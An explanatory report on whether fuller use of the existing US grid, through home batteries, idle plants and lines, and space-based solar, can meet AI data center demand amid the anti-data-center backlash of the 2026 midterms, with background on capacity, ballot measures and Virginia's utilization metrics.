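# Grid flexibility as an answer to the data center backlash after the 2026 US midterms

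## What did the two chief executives propose, and what does it assume about the grid?

Grid flexibility is the ability to move, cut or replace electricity demand in the hours when the power system is strained. Utilities have long done this, for example by paying factories to shut down on the hottest afternoons. It has recently become part of the debate about artificial intelligence because the data centers that train and run AI models use a lot of power, and many Americans now oppose building them, partly out of concern about their own electricity bills. In November 2026, about two weeks after midterm elections in which many winning candidates had campaigned against data centers, two energy executives told a business audience in Detroit that the country could meet much of this new demand by using its existing equipment more fully.

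The two chief executives were Mary Powell of Sunrun, which installs solar panels and batteries in homes, and Abdullah Al-Shakarchi of Overview Energy, a start-up building satellites to beam solar power to Earth. They spoke together at the Fortune 500 Innovation Forum. Garfinkle (2026) moderated the session and reported it for Fortune on 19 November in *Sunrun and Overview Energy CEOs say the answer to AI’s energy problem*.

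Fortune's article identifies Al-Shakarchi as "co-CEO" in the text and "Chief Executive Officer" under the photograph. "Co-CEO" is correct, since a September feature, *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* (2026), names Darko Filipi as the other co-CEO. An undated World Economic Forum profile lists the company's founder, Marc Berte, as CEO, and presumably predates the present arrangement.

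### What each company sells

Sunrun offers solar panels and batteries by subscription, with no upfront payment. Its *Tear Sheet*, a fact sheet for investors, also mentions energy services for utilities and the grid, the smaller line of business that involves data centers. A battery in a customer's garage sits idle for many hours, and Sunrun can earn from it a second time if a utility or technology company will pay for its output when it is needed. On Volts, an energy podcast, a Sunrun executive described a "hard pivot" from selling solar panels with the occasional battery to building a "distributed power plant".

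Powell was already in talks with data center developers in October 2024, about two years before the election, and Sunrun's shares briefly rose more than 5% on the news, according to Energy Connects' *Sunrun in Talks to Supply Solar to Data Centers, CEO Says*. In June 2026 Sunrun joined Tesla and the home-energy company Renew Home in offering to pool more than 16 gigawatts of household batteries, solar panels and thermostats for the data center boom, according to Miller (2026), in *Tapping Smart Homes to Power Data Centers*. By August Powell was telling investors about "unlocking value from the customers and assets we already have", as quoted by Martucci (2026) in *Sunrun pursues direct-sales transition amid industry headwinds*. The Detroit argument is similar, but it is about the national grid rather than Sunrun's customers.

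Latitude Media published *How data centers can help bring solar and batteries to homes* (2026) four days after Fortune's report. It is a sponsored interview, so it is in effect Sunrun's own pitch. Sunrun wants hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to fund solar panels and batteries in people's homes. In return, their data centers would connect to the grid sooner. Under this kind of deal, which the industry calls "bring your own capacity," a large customer pays for new capacity or demand cuts to offset its own load.

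Overview is at a much earlier stage and has not yet beamed power from orbit. Overview Energy lists laboratory and airplane transfers as complete and plans one from low Earth orbit in 2028. Its receivers are ordinary solar farms, which are dark for half the day, so its market is underused solar farms. Meta has already signed up for as much as 1 gigawatt. In the September feature, Al-Shakarchi says that anyone not in the queue today will wait a long time and give competitors an advantage.

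People with less to sell have made similar requests. Martucci (2026), in *Sunrun ‘distributed data center’ pilot taps its home solar and battery network*, noted in July that ratepayer and clean energy advocates were pressing hyperscalers to subsidize home solar, batteries and energy efficiency. Sunrun's stake therefore doesn't discredit the idea, but it is a good reason to treat any number given on stage in Detroit as a sales claim until someone independent reaches the same number.

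### Power, energy and the peak

Power and energy are easy to confuse because their units sound alike. Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, and large amounts are measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW. Energy is the total that accumulates as power flows over time, measured here in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A data center that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 24 GWh a day and 8,760 GWh a year.

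Batteries are rated for both power and energy. A home battery that delivers up to 5 kilowatts and stores 10 kilowatt-hours can run at full output for two hours. When Powell told the audience that Sunrun sits on top of "gigawatt-hours of energy", she was referring to storage capacity. The 5 GWh that Sunrun reports would supply that 1 GW data center for about five hours if every battery began full and the households kept nothing back, after which the batteries would need recharging. The figure doesn't show how many gigawatts the batteries could deliver at once, which is often what a grid operator most wants to know.

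The timing of demand matters to the operator because supply has to match load (the demand on the system at any given time) second by second, and storage is still small compared with what the country uses in a day. Planners therefore size power plants and lines for the peak, the few hours of highest demand in the year, which usually fall on hot summer afternoons and evenings or very cold winter mornings. They also add a reserve in case plants break down. Much of this equipment is little used for the rest of the year, so grid utilization (the share of capacity in use over a period) is low by design.

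Suppose a grid's load averages 60 GW over the year and peaks at 100 GW. It has 115 GW of power plants, which gives it a 15% reserve at the peak. Its utilization is 60/115, or about 52%. A developer then asks to connect 5 GW of data centers that run at full power day and night. The operator would hardly notice them on a mild April night. But the annual peak would rise to 105 GW, and a planner who wanted to keep the 15% reserve would need almost 6 GW of new power plants.

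Suppose next that, without the data centers, the load on this grid exceeds 95 GW in only 80 hours of the year. If something keeps the total at or below 100 GW during those hours, the planner does not need the new plants, and the data centers still get their full 5 GW from the grid more than 99% of the time. The data centers might draw less power for a few hours, which is called curtailment. They might shift some computing to another time or region, or switch to their own generators. Batteries in other people's houses might also make up the difference. These are all forms of flexibility. A grid's headroom is the extra load it can serve in this way without exceeding its planned peak.

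The invented grid leaves out some of the limits on a real one. It has no transmission lines, whereas a real line can be full while power plants at either end of it stand idle. Real operators also take plants out of service for repairs in spring and autumn, so some of the capacity that looks spare in April is unavailable.

In California, households covered an hour of tight supply during a heatwave on the evening of 9 September 2026. Bonner (2026) reported in *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* that home batteries discharged a record of more than 580 MW to the state's grid. Many small devices controlled together to act like one power plant are called a virtual power plant. Megawatts measure the rate of supply, so the batteries matched a little over half the draw of a 1 GW data center only while they were discharging, whereas the data center would have kept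 drawing its gigawatt all night.

Peak demand also affects household bills through the capacity price. In some regions, the grid operator pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling energy. One such operator, PJM, serves 13 states from New Jersey to northern Illinois. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and buys the commitments at auction, and the cost passes through to customers. At an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt per day, a 1 GW plant would collect $36.5 million a year for being available.

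In a capacity auction, old plants generally receive the same price as new ones. So if the forecast peak rises faster than supply, customers pay more for the whole fleet, including forty-year-old plants, and a fairly small change in the forecast can greatly change the total they pay. That explains much of the appeal of reducing the peak. Where there is no capacity auction, customers usually pay for meeting the peak through the rates that a state regulator allows a utility to charge for what it has built.

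### The argument, step by step

Powell and Al-Shakarchi's remarks on stage can be arranged as six premises, though neither of them set out a formal argument.

1. Power plants and transmission lines are underused. This is Al-Shakarchi's claim. He put gas plants at "60, 70% utilized", depending on the place, and added that transmission "often sits doing nothing".
2. Batteries already in homes can do more for the grid. This one is Powell's. The grid uses some of Sunrun's stored energy now, she said, and she sees the next couple of years as a chance to "crack that wide open".
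3. New supply can reach existing solar farms at night. Al-Shakarchi again: satellites could switch the farms on after dark and so cover a quarter of the growth in US load over the next decade.
4. Using what exists means building less. Al-Shakarchi said so directly: better use of existing assets "lets us lower the amount of things that we need to build".
5. Building less costs households less. Powell came nearest to this when she said that fuller use of home batteries could "make the grid more financially viable for everybody". The step from fewer projects to smaller bills is an inference from her remark.
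6. Cheaper power would ease the opposition to data centers. This is a reconstruction. Al-Shakarchi said that voters had confirmed what the industry knew, that prices are high and people are scared of data centers, and that "the grid needs to step up to fix these challenges".

The headline of Fortune's article places "the answer" to AI's energy problem on the existing grid, but the article itself says "much of the answer", and Al-Shakarchi began by acknowledging, "We need more generation, that's true". Tesla's Colby Hastings, making the same pitch for the partnership with Sunrun and Renew Home, told the trade publication Microgrid Knowledge that "a huge piece of the answer is already in place". "Much of the answer" is therefore the fair claim to test, since neither of them claimed the existing grid was the whole answer, but it is vague. The closest Fortune's account comes to a number is Al-Shakarchi's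 figure of a quarter of the growth, which depends on satellites that have not flown and would leave the other three quarters to others.

Three of the six premises concern separate sources of help (idle plants, home batteries and solar farms at night), so the argument can still hold if one of them fails. If Overview never delivers any power, for example, the case for Sunrun's batteries does not change. The other three premises form a chain, so the argument fails if any one of them does. If using more of the existing grid does not lead anyone to build less, the promised saving will not occur, and if the saving never reaches households, the politics will stay as they are.

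### What the premises take for granted

A gas plant that runs at 65% of its capacity over a year may still run at 100% in the hours that determine whether the grid needs another plant. Spare capacity in April doesn't help a data center during a July heatwave. Al-Shakarchi's figure therefore supports his case only if some form of flexibility covers the hours when supply is tight. Running the plants harder the rest of the time would reduce the need to build new ones, but it would require more gas.

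Home batteries are limited in a different way because they only store energy, losing a little in the process, and generate none. A household may also have bought its battery to keep the lights on in a storm or to avoid buying power in the expensive evening hours. Powell's premise holds only if the household can spare some stored energy when the grid needs it and agrees to supply it, presumably for a payment.

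Overview is proposing new generation rather than flexibility, though Fortune's introduction uses the word "flexibility" for both companies. The plan reuses a solar farm's panels, land and grid connection, and moves the new construction into orbit. Al-Shakarchi's phrase "without building anything new on the ground" is accurate, but carefully limited to the ground. The September feature describes thousands of satellites, each about the size of two football fields. Whether that counts as building less is debatable and depends heavily on launch costs.

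The figure of a quarter has appeared in two forms. In the September feature, Filipi estimated that Overview could meet a quarter of the country's need for "new energy" over the next ten years. In Detroit, Al-Shakarchi spoke of a quarter of "load growth". These may be loose wordings of one estimate, but energy and load are different quantities. A source that supplies power through the night can add many gigawatt-hours to the year's total and still do little for a peak at five on a summer afternoon, when the solar farms already have sunlight. It would do far more for a peak after dark.

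The two executives also see different roles for transmission lines. Powell wants power "generated right where it's needed", on the roof or in the garage, which would make long lines less important. Al-Shakarchi wants to fill those lines at night. Asked whether their products compete, he called the pair "a great partnership". In his example, Overview could light up a solar farm overnight and send the power over otherwise idle lines to top off home batteries before a storm or an evening peak. The two approaches can work together if the idle lines run from the solar farms to the towns where the batteries are, and if the local wires there can carry the extra current.

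Grid flexibility reduces construction only if the grid operator counts a household battery, or a data center's promise to cut its demand, as a substitute for a power plant. Otherwise, a utility may build the plant anyway, and customers will pay for both the plant and the flexibility.

Data centers can lower household rates if they raise a utility's sales by a larger percentage than its fixed costs. A utility with $10 billion a year of fixed costs that sells 500 billion kilowatt-hours has to recover 2 cents on each. If data centers raise its sales to 550 billion and its fixed costs don't change, the figure drops to about 1.8 cents, and all customers benefit, at least where regulators pass the savings along. If serving the data centers adds $2 billion a year in fixed costs for new plants and lines, the figure rises to nearly 2.2 cents and everybody pays more. Powell's "financially viable for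 everybody" describes the case where rates fall. Her audience had reason to want that, since by her own figure electric rates have risen about 35% in five years.

The reconstruction is weakest on the politics. People outside Detroit also hope that a better power supply might calm the opposition. Foust (2026), in *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*, found advocates of space solar power making the same connection after the election, while others proposed putting the data centers themselves into orbit. But Al-Shakarchi named two complaints, high prices and fear of data centers, and a lower bill addresses only the first. He also called data centers "clearly inevitable in many ways", but at least 14 Ohio municipalities had just passed bans or restrictions on them, which suggests that many voters disagree.

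## How did data centers figure in the 2026 midterms?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and at least five Republican-held governorships in the elections of 3 November 2026. Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers or make them pay more. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against them in 40. The issue's effect on votes in the larger races is much harder to determine, because Democrats had several other advantages that year.

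### What the winners promised

In Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat with a plan that called for "no rate hikes" and for data centers to pay for their own energy demand. He rallied in front of a data center campus in Saline Township two months after OpenAI and Oracle broke ground there, according to *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026). In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown unseated Republican Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers" because of deals Husted had worked on as lieutenant governor. Brown campaigned on ending tax breaks for data center companies and making them pay for the utilities their campuses use.

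Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, wants a moratorium on data center construction until the state passes a law addressing the effects on water, electricity, air and property rights (Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Axios). She also promised to end subsidies and tax breaks for the major developers.

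*Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the pledges in Ohio and Georgia. Amy Acton of Ohio called for a moratorium that would exempt developers who agree to cover all their utility costs, use union labor and meet environmental standards. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia promised a temporary statewide pause while the state studies how data centers affect electricity bills, communities and the environment. The Associated Press also counted the winners in Nevada and Iowa among the candidates with a hard line on data centers, in a report ABC News published as *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

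Acton's conditions could allow a flexible data center if the company pays for its own capacity, perhaps by funding batteries in other people's homes. But a general pause like the one Bottoms proposed would stop a new project no matter how little it added to peak demand.

Republican candidates also backed limits on data centers. Mike Rogers, who lost to El-Sayed, said in August that he supported a one-year moratorium. Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost to Acton, had also proposed a moratorium. Byron Donalds proposed restrictions in Florida and won the governorship. In Wisconsin, Democratic governor-elect David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium, but supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue. He also said he would abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

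Abbott had gone further than any of them, since he was in office and could act. He initially supported data centers, but in June he told Texas regulators to draft rules making the centers pay for the energy infrastructure they use. In August he halted approvals of new grid connections while regulators audited the proposed projects. Later he had regulators pause new data center permits until they finished auditing electricity and water use. Hinojosa called his tough talk "nothing more than an election year stunt."

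Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, looked at the 34 races for governor in which the AP had called a winner. It found that 32 of the winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoria. The second number is more informative because "stronger regulation" can mean very little.

### The ballot measures

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), written for the lobbying arm of the law firm Duane Morris, gives the fullest breakdown of the local votes. It is based on a list kept by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of elections. Of the 41 measures on 3 November, 40 ended in a result that limits data centers and one in a result that favors them. All six votes earlier in the year went against data centers. They included a roughly 2-to-1 vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in April, which *Wisconsin city passes nation’s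 first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described as the first of its kind. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Ballotpedia counted 47 measures in 2026 up to 13 November, 46 of which ended in a result that limits development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

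*Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 5 November, gave a different score. It reported that restrictive measures across ten states had gone "43-1", with an average of 75% of voters in favor of restrictions. The article gives no source for the score, and its total of 44 measures matches neither of Ballotpedia's totals, which are 41 for election day and 47 for the year so far. Curi had used Ballotpedia's figure of 41 a day earlier, and Fortune used it too.

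Axios most likely used another list or added some of the earlier votes. Lists of local measures differ, partly because the information is scattered. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, had to collect Maine's results town by town for its separate tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), because the state doesn't report local questions. Ballotpedia's list also grew from 38 measures for the year in September (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*) to 50 in early November. It reached 51 by mid-November, apparently because Hollis, Maine, had called a vote for December.

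The count also depends on what qualifies as a data center measure. Redbud includes a measure only when the question itself is about data centers. Ballotpedia's list of 41 includes a Kansas prohibition on a type of battery storage system, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and a stricter list might leave that measure out. The discrepancy hardly matters politically, since the restrictive side won about 98% of the contests on either count.

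"Restrictions won" is slightly imprecise, because a yes vote would have limited data centers in only 28 of the 41 measures. In the other 13, it would have allowed or supported them. Only one result favored data centers, so voters must have passed 27 or 28 restrictions and rejected 12 or 13 proposals that would have helped a project. This probably explains why Curi's first article, written from early returns, reported that only "about two dozen" restrictions had passed.

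Montminy sorts the year's 50 measures into 24 bans and moratoria, 10 advisory questions with no legal force, 9 decisions on specific projects and 7 rules on approval or zoning. Four of the advisory questions asked residents of townships in Madison County, Illinois, whether to permit data centers at all.

The 75% average describes the places that voted, not the country as a whole. Most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized, since 31 of the 38 measures on the September list had reached the ballot by citizen petition. If the average weights every measure equally, a village also counts for as much as a city. National opposition is broad but somewhat lower. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by University of Massachusetts researchers, 65% opposed building data centers in their own community.

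### Sunbury, Ohio

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, more than any other state. Fortune's figure of at least 14 Ohio municipalities with new bans or restrictions dates from the early hours after the vote, so it is a minimum. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some towns, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, while Sunbury, Conneaut, Defiance and Oregon banned only data centers above 25 megawatts. Many measures around the country use that threshold, which exempts small facilities but covers the hyperscalers, whose largest sites can draw forty times as much power.

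Sunbury is a small city in Delaware County, north of Columbus, where Amazon had announced a data center. The measure amends the city's charter to bar construction of data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Supporters told The Columbus Focal that the Amazon plan was a driving force behind their campaign (*Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo*, 2026). One of them, Trey Dockendorf, objected mainly to the site, saying "it's literally next door to some homes."

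The amendment takes effect when the county board of elections certifies the results. In mid-November the city manager, Daryl Hennessy, said the legal team was still working out what it would mean for Amazon. Dockendorf argued that the vote should stop the project because the city had not yet approved a development agreement.

Hennessy described the limit as 25 megawatts "of power per month", which confuses a rate with a quantity. It presumably means the highest draw in any month, which utilities commonly use to bill large customers. If so, a large data center could not get under the limit by promising to cut back at the grid's peak, because it would still draw far more than 25 megawatts the rest of the time.

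Trenton, in the southwest of the state, passed a similar limit by 80 to 20 (Knobel 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). The vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center and cast doubt on another that the developer Prologis was already building (Nissley 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Campaigners had also wanted to put a 25-megawatt limit in the Ohio constitution, but they missed the July deadline for the 413,487 signatures they needed. They now aim for November 2027.

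### How much did the issue decide?

The AP reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Voters in its exit polls named the cost of living as a top issue, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the Democratic wins more to affordability, the Iran war and President Trump's unpopularity than to data centers. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, and they won in states as different as Texas, South Carolina and Iowa. Gains that widespread suggest national causes more than a dispute about where to build data centers.

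Polls that rank issues may understate how much data centers mattered, because many voters met the issue through their electricity bills. Gioino argues that in much of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic the monthly bill was the clearest sign of the rising cost of living, and candidates of both parties blamed data centers for it. A voter who angrily blamed a data center for their bill would probably still have told a pollster that their top issue was the cost of living.

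By contrast, 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data center development "crucial" to their vote, and 56% called it a "major" factor. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) takes these figures from a social media post. They don't necessarily contradict the AP, since a voter can call several issues major factors and still rank prices higher. The question also covered AI as a whole, so some of those voters may have been thinking about jobs or their children's schools.

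Garofalo, who works for Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against corporate power, makes a more careful claim than his title suggests. He grants that high prices, the war and the usual midterm swing "all predicted a Democratic victory", and says that few people foresaw its scale. He argues that anger at high costs and corporate control had been visible for months in local fights over data centers before it reached the general election. If he is right, those fights were an early sign of the result and only partly a cause of it.

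In a Talking Points Memo article of 26 November, University of Massachusetts researchers suggest that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related, and that ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt Republicans. Their August survey found that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. An issue on which half of a party's voters agree with its opponents could well cost that party votes. But the survey measured opinions about data centers more than two months before election day, so it can't show that people switched parties over them.

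Campaigns treated data centers as an issue that could win votes. They spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the topic by more than three to one. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat since 1986 to win election as Texas agriculture commissioner, told the AP that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere feared for their water. Tucker may be wrong about why he won, but his victory was unusual for a Democrat in Texas.

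A large effect is harder to believe because some Republican candidates also tried to restrict data centers. Both nominees for governor of Ohio proposed moratoria, so voters who cared only about that issue had little reason to prefer either, unless they trusted one more. Abbott had halted approvals and still lost. The Ohio Senate race is better evidence that the backlash mattered, since Brown and Husted had such different records. Logan Phillips, who runs an election forecasting site, told Fortune that Brown took up the issue "way before anyone else" while Husted had attended ribbon cuttings for data centers across the state.

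Hostility to the technology industry did not prevail in every ballot contest. The morning after the election, a California measure to impose a 5% wealth tax on people with more than $1 billion appeared headed for defeat, although prominent Democrats, and not only technology executives, had opposed it.

The local measures are the best evidence of what voters think about data centers, because voters could judge the issue separately from parties, prices and the war. Opponents of data centers won nearly everywhere the issue was on the ballot. The issue seems to have had a modest effect on the races for Congress and governor. Opposing data centers did candidates little harm and probably helped some of them, but Democrats would likely have had a good year without the issue.

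### What the winners can do, and when

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the new governors take office that month. Even with the change of control in Congress, any new restriction would have to pass both chambers and, if Trump vetoed it, win two-thirds of each to override him. The Massachusetts researchers still think Democrats have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress.

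Governors can act more directly, including through their influence over permits, regulation and state tax incentives, though some of these actions require the legislature. Of the five states whose governorships flipped, only Nevada was on the AP's list of states where Democrats newly won full control of the government. Hinojosa, Acton and Bottoms may therefore find it easier to arrange a pause than to repeal tax breaks, because a repeal generally requires a vote of lawmakers.

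Texas matters most to the industry, with 41% of the new US data center capacity planned for 2028, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Curi. Most of the data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, so a short pause would change little, but one of more than six months would cause long delays. Hinojosa has tied her pause to the legislative session that ends in mid-2027, so it would last close to six months even if lawmakers agree on a bill. If they don't, she will have to call a special session, extend the pause or give it up, because the Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year.

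Curi reports that about 60% of the capacity planned nationwide for 2028 is at risk of delay, though most analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. Virginia, the largest data center hub, is already run by Democrats, and labor unions are among the buildout's biggest supporters.

Three towns scheduled further votes for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will hold two referendums on 1 December on up to $55 billion in bonds to finance a data center project, but not a direct vote on whether to build it. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium. The day after the midterms, its select board lowered the size at which the moratorium would apply from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a ban with the now familiar threshold of 25 megawatts.

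## How much of the existing grid stands unused?

Over a year, the United States uses only about half of its grid's capacity, so Al-Shakarchi was right that a lot of equipment stands idle. Far less is idle when demand peaks, and operators have to keep some in reserve in case other equipment fails.

### Gas plants

The usual measure of how hard a power plant works is its capacity factor, which compares the energy it produced with the most it could have produced by running at full power the whole time:

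capacity factor = energy produced ÷ (capacity × hours in the period)

Load factor is a similar ratio for demand, and it shows how steady a load is:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A data center that draws almost the same power day and night has a load factor near 100%. The invented grid described earlier, with an average load of 60 GW and a peak of 100 GW, has a load factor of 60%. Its utilization is lower, at 52%, because utilization also counts its 15 GW of reserve plants. The lower 48 states have a similar load factor, about 65%. Their load peaked at about 759 GW in July 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and averaged roughly 500 GW over that year.

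Al-Shakarchi's "60, 70% utilized" is a capacity factor, and it is a little high even for the busiest type of gas plant. Combined-cycle plants burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to drive a second, so they get more electricity from their fuel and run the most. The Energy Information Administration put their average capacity factor at about 57% in 2022, up from 40% in 2008. Newer, more efficient ones run more, so 60 or 70% is plausible for many individual plants. Simple-cycle plants have no second turbine. They cost less to build and more to run, and utilities use them mainly when demand peaks, with capacity factors in the low teens. The country's roughly 500 GW of gas plants produced about 1,800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, a little over 40% of what they could have.

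So gas plants are idle more often than Al-Shakarchi said, but this helps his case less than it seems to, because a yearly average doesn't show what a plant can spare when demand peaks. A 1 GW plant with a capacity factor of 65% produces about 5,690 GWh a year and leaves about 3,070 GWh unused, enough on paper to run a 350 MW data center around the clock. But the plant might run at full power for 4,500 hours, at half power for about 2,390 hours, and not at all for the remaining 1,870, when demand is low or the plant is under repair. The hottest evening of the year would almost certainly fall within the full-power hours, when the plant has nothing to spare. Today's grid batteries couldn't carry over its surplus from the spring, because they store energy for hours rather than months.

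In most of those 4,500 hours the operator can still start a simple-cycle plant, so one plant running at full output doesn't mean the grid is short of power. Much of the idle gas capacity is in simple-cycle plants. They burn more gas for each unit of electricity, and some have air permits that limit their hours. Supply gets tight in the few hours when nearly all of them are running too.

Some of the grid's nominal capacity is also unavailable in those hours. Gas turbines produce less in hot weather because hot air is thinner. In severe cold, equipment can freeze and gas can run short. On the morning of 24 December 2022, during a winter storm, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of service, and most of that was gas.

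### Why transmission lines run below their limits

Research partly supports the claim that transmission "often sits doing nothing". Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports that a Stanford University study found lines in the western United States use 18 to 52% of their available capacity even at peak times, and about 30% on average. The site also credits the Stanford researchers with finding room for another 76 to 215 GW of demand, but that range appears to come from a Duke University study of how much load the grid could add if data centers cut back at the peak.

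A line carrying 30% of its rating can't take on the full other 70%, because operators must be able to lose any one line or power plant without a wider failure. If two identical 1,000 MW lines connect a group of power plants to a city and one fails, its power moves to the other almost instantly. The operator therefore can't send more than about 1,000 MW over the pair, so each line runs at about half its rating even on the busiest day of the year. With three such lines, the safe total is 2,000 MW, and each can run at two thirds of its rating. The same principle applies across the whole network, though the limit is somewhat looser in practice because lines can usually exceed their normal rating for a short time in an emergency.

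The room left on each line lets it carry extra power when other lines fail. Without enough of it, outages can spread. In August 2003, several lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. Their power moved to other lines, which then overloaded, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity.

Current heats a power line, which makes the wire expand and sag. The line's thermal rating is the most current it can carry without sagging too close to the ground or damaging the metal. Utilities have traditionally set a fixed rating by assuming a hot, sunny day with little wind. The line can safely carry more in a cool breeze, but air conditioning seldom drives demand to its peak in that weather. On very long lines, which are common in the West, the limit usually comes from the need to keep voltage steady and distant generators synchronized,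 and the line reaches that limit well before the wire gets too hot.

Bottlenecks are also local. Power divides among all the available paths, regardless of the route a buyer and seller agree on, and more of it takes the paths with less electrical resistance. One short line can therefore fill up while nearby lines have plenty of room, and the operator has to limit the flow across the whole area to protect that line. The usual remedy is to run a more expensive plant on the far side of the bottleneck. Oliver Kerr, a managing director at the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, told Latitude Media that higher utilization could make this worse, since a fuller grid would force operators to rely more on costly gas plants near cities.

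### Ways to free some of the room

Dynamic line rating replaces a power line's fixed rating with one that changes with the weather. Sensors on the line, or detailed weather data, show how much the wind and air are cooling the wire, and software recalculates the rating every hour or every few minutes. A line with a fixed rating of 1,000 MW might carry 1,200 MW on a cool, breezy night. On a still August afternoon, the calculated rating may be equal to or lower than the fixed one. NEMA, the trade association for makers of electrical equipment, says only that the technology adds capacity "in favorable weather".

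Dynamic ratings are seriously limited on a grid that peaks on summer afternoons, because they help most when there is already power to spare. They are more useful where demand peaks on freezing mornings, because cold air cools the wires just as heating demand rises. They also help on windy days, because the wind that generates the power also cools the lines carrying it.

Power-flow controls address the uneven division of power among paths. Suppose two lines run between the same two places and each can carry 1,000 MW, but one has twice the impedance (electrical resistance plus the effects of alternating current) of the other. The line with lower impedance takes two thirds of the power, so it reaches its limit when the total is 1,500 MW and the other line is carrying only 500 MW. A device that raises the impedance of the fuller line can even out the flow, so that the pair carries 2,000 MW without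 a new line. The operator would still have to keep spare capacity in case of a failure, but a controller can help with that too by steering power away from a line in trouble.

A utility can also hang better wire on its existing towers. NEMA says advanced cables can double the power a line carries. Replacing the wire requires construction, but much less than building a new route. NEMA says new transmission and distribution lines are 5 to 10 years away.

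Martucci (2026) reports in *Utility, tech officials see opportunities to increase grid utilization* that panelists at an energy conference in Houston said specialized AI models and such grid technologies could help, but that the industry already has the basic tools for a more flexible grid. These technologies have spread slowly partly because of how utilities earn money. Kerr pointed out that utilities are paid according to how much capital they spend, so they have little reason to prefer a sensor to a new line.

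### The first utilization filings

According to Canary Media, utilities have long resisted collecting and reporting figures on how fully they use their equipment, partly because low numbers could weaken the case for building more. Virginia is the first state to require these figures by law. Governor Abigail Spanberger proposed the bill soon after winning an election in which rising electricity costs were a major worry.

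The law is the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct certain electric utilities to petition the State Corporation* (2026). It gave the state's two large utilities, Dominion Energy and Appalachian Power, until 15 October 2026 to propose utilization metrics to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates them. The proposals had to include:

- the peak load on the distribution system, meaning the local wires and substations, as a share of its total capacity
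- the load delivered over the distribution system as a share of what it could deliver
- the percentage of electricity lost along the way
- an analysis of constrained circuits
- an evaluation of how the distribution system performs at its peaks

All five concern local distribution. The utilities also had to assess their transmission systems against "optimal utilization", but the act sets no specific measure for transmission and leaves out power plants. The filings are therefore an imperfect test of what Al-Shakarchi said in Detroit. They are more relevant to Powell's batteries, which connect to the local wires, than to gas plants or the high-voltage lines that usually serve the largest data centers.

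A utility that ran its wires closer to capacity would do better on the second measure but worse on the third, because losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. If a line loses 2 MW when carrying 100 MW, it loses about 8 MW when carrying 200 MW, so the share lost doubles from 2% to 4%.

*What to know about the nation's first grid utilization metrics* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the filings show vast headroom outside peak hours alongside rapidly growing data center bottlenecks. A single substation can have both. For example, a substation that can deliver 100 MW might serve an average load of 50 MW and a peak of 95 MW. If a developer asks for 40 MW around the clock, the substation could supply it in an average hour with 10 MW to spare, but at the peak it has room for only 5 MW. The utility would have to refuse, expand the substation or find 35 MW of flexibility for the hours when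 capacity is short.

Data centers also tend to cluster, so many of them compete for the same grid capacity. By December 2025, Dominion Energy Virginia had contracts at various stages for data centers totaling about 48.5 GW, Utility Dive reported, after a decade in which data center demand grew 20% a year. Some of those projects may never go ahead. But spare capacity in a rural county helps only developers who are willing to build away from the existing clusters.

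The commission must now decide which measures to approve and how to apply them to individual substations and feeders, the circuits that run from a substation to a neighborhood. It can also require seasonal figures, so that a mild April isn't averaged with a hot July. Where appropriate, it must set a timeline for each utility to raise its utilization and explain how the results may affect later requests to recover the cost of new equipment from customers.

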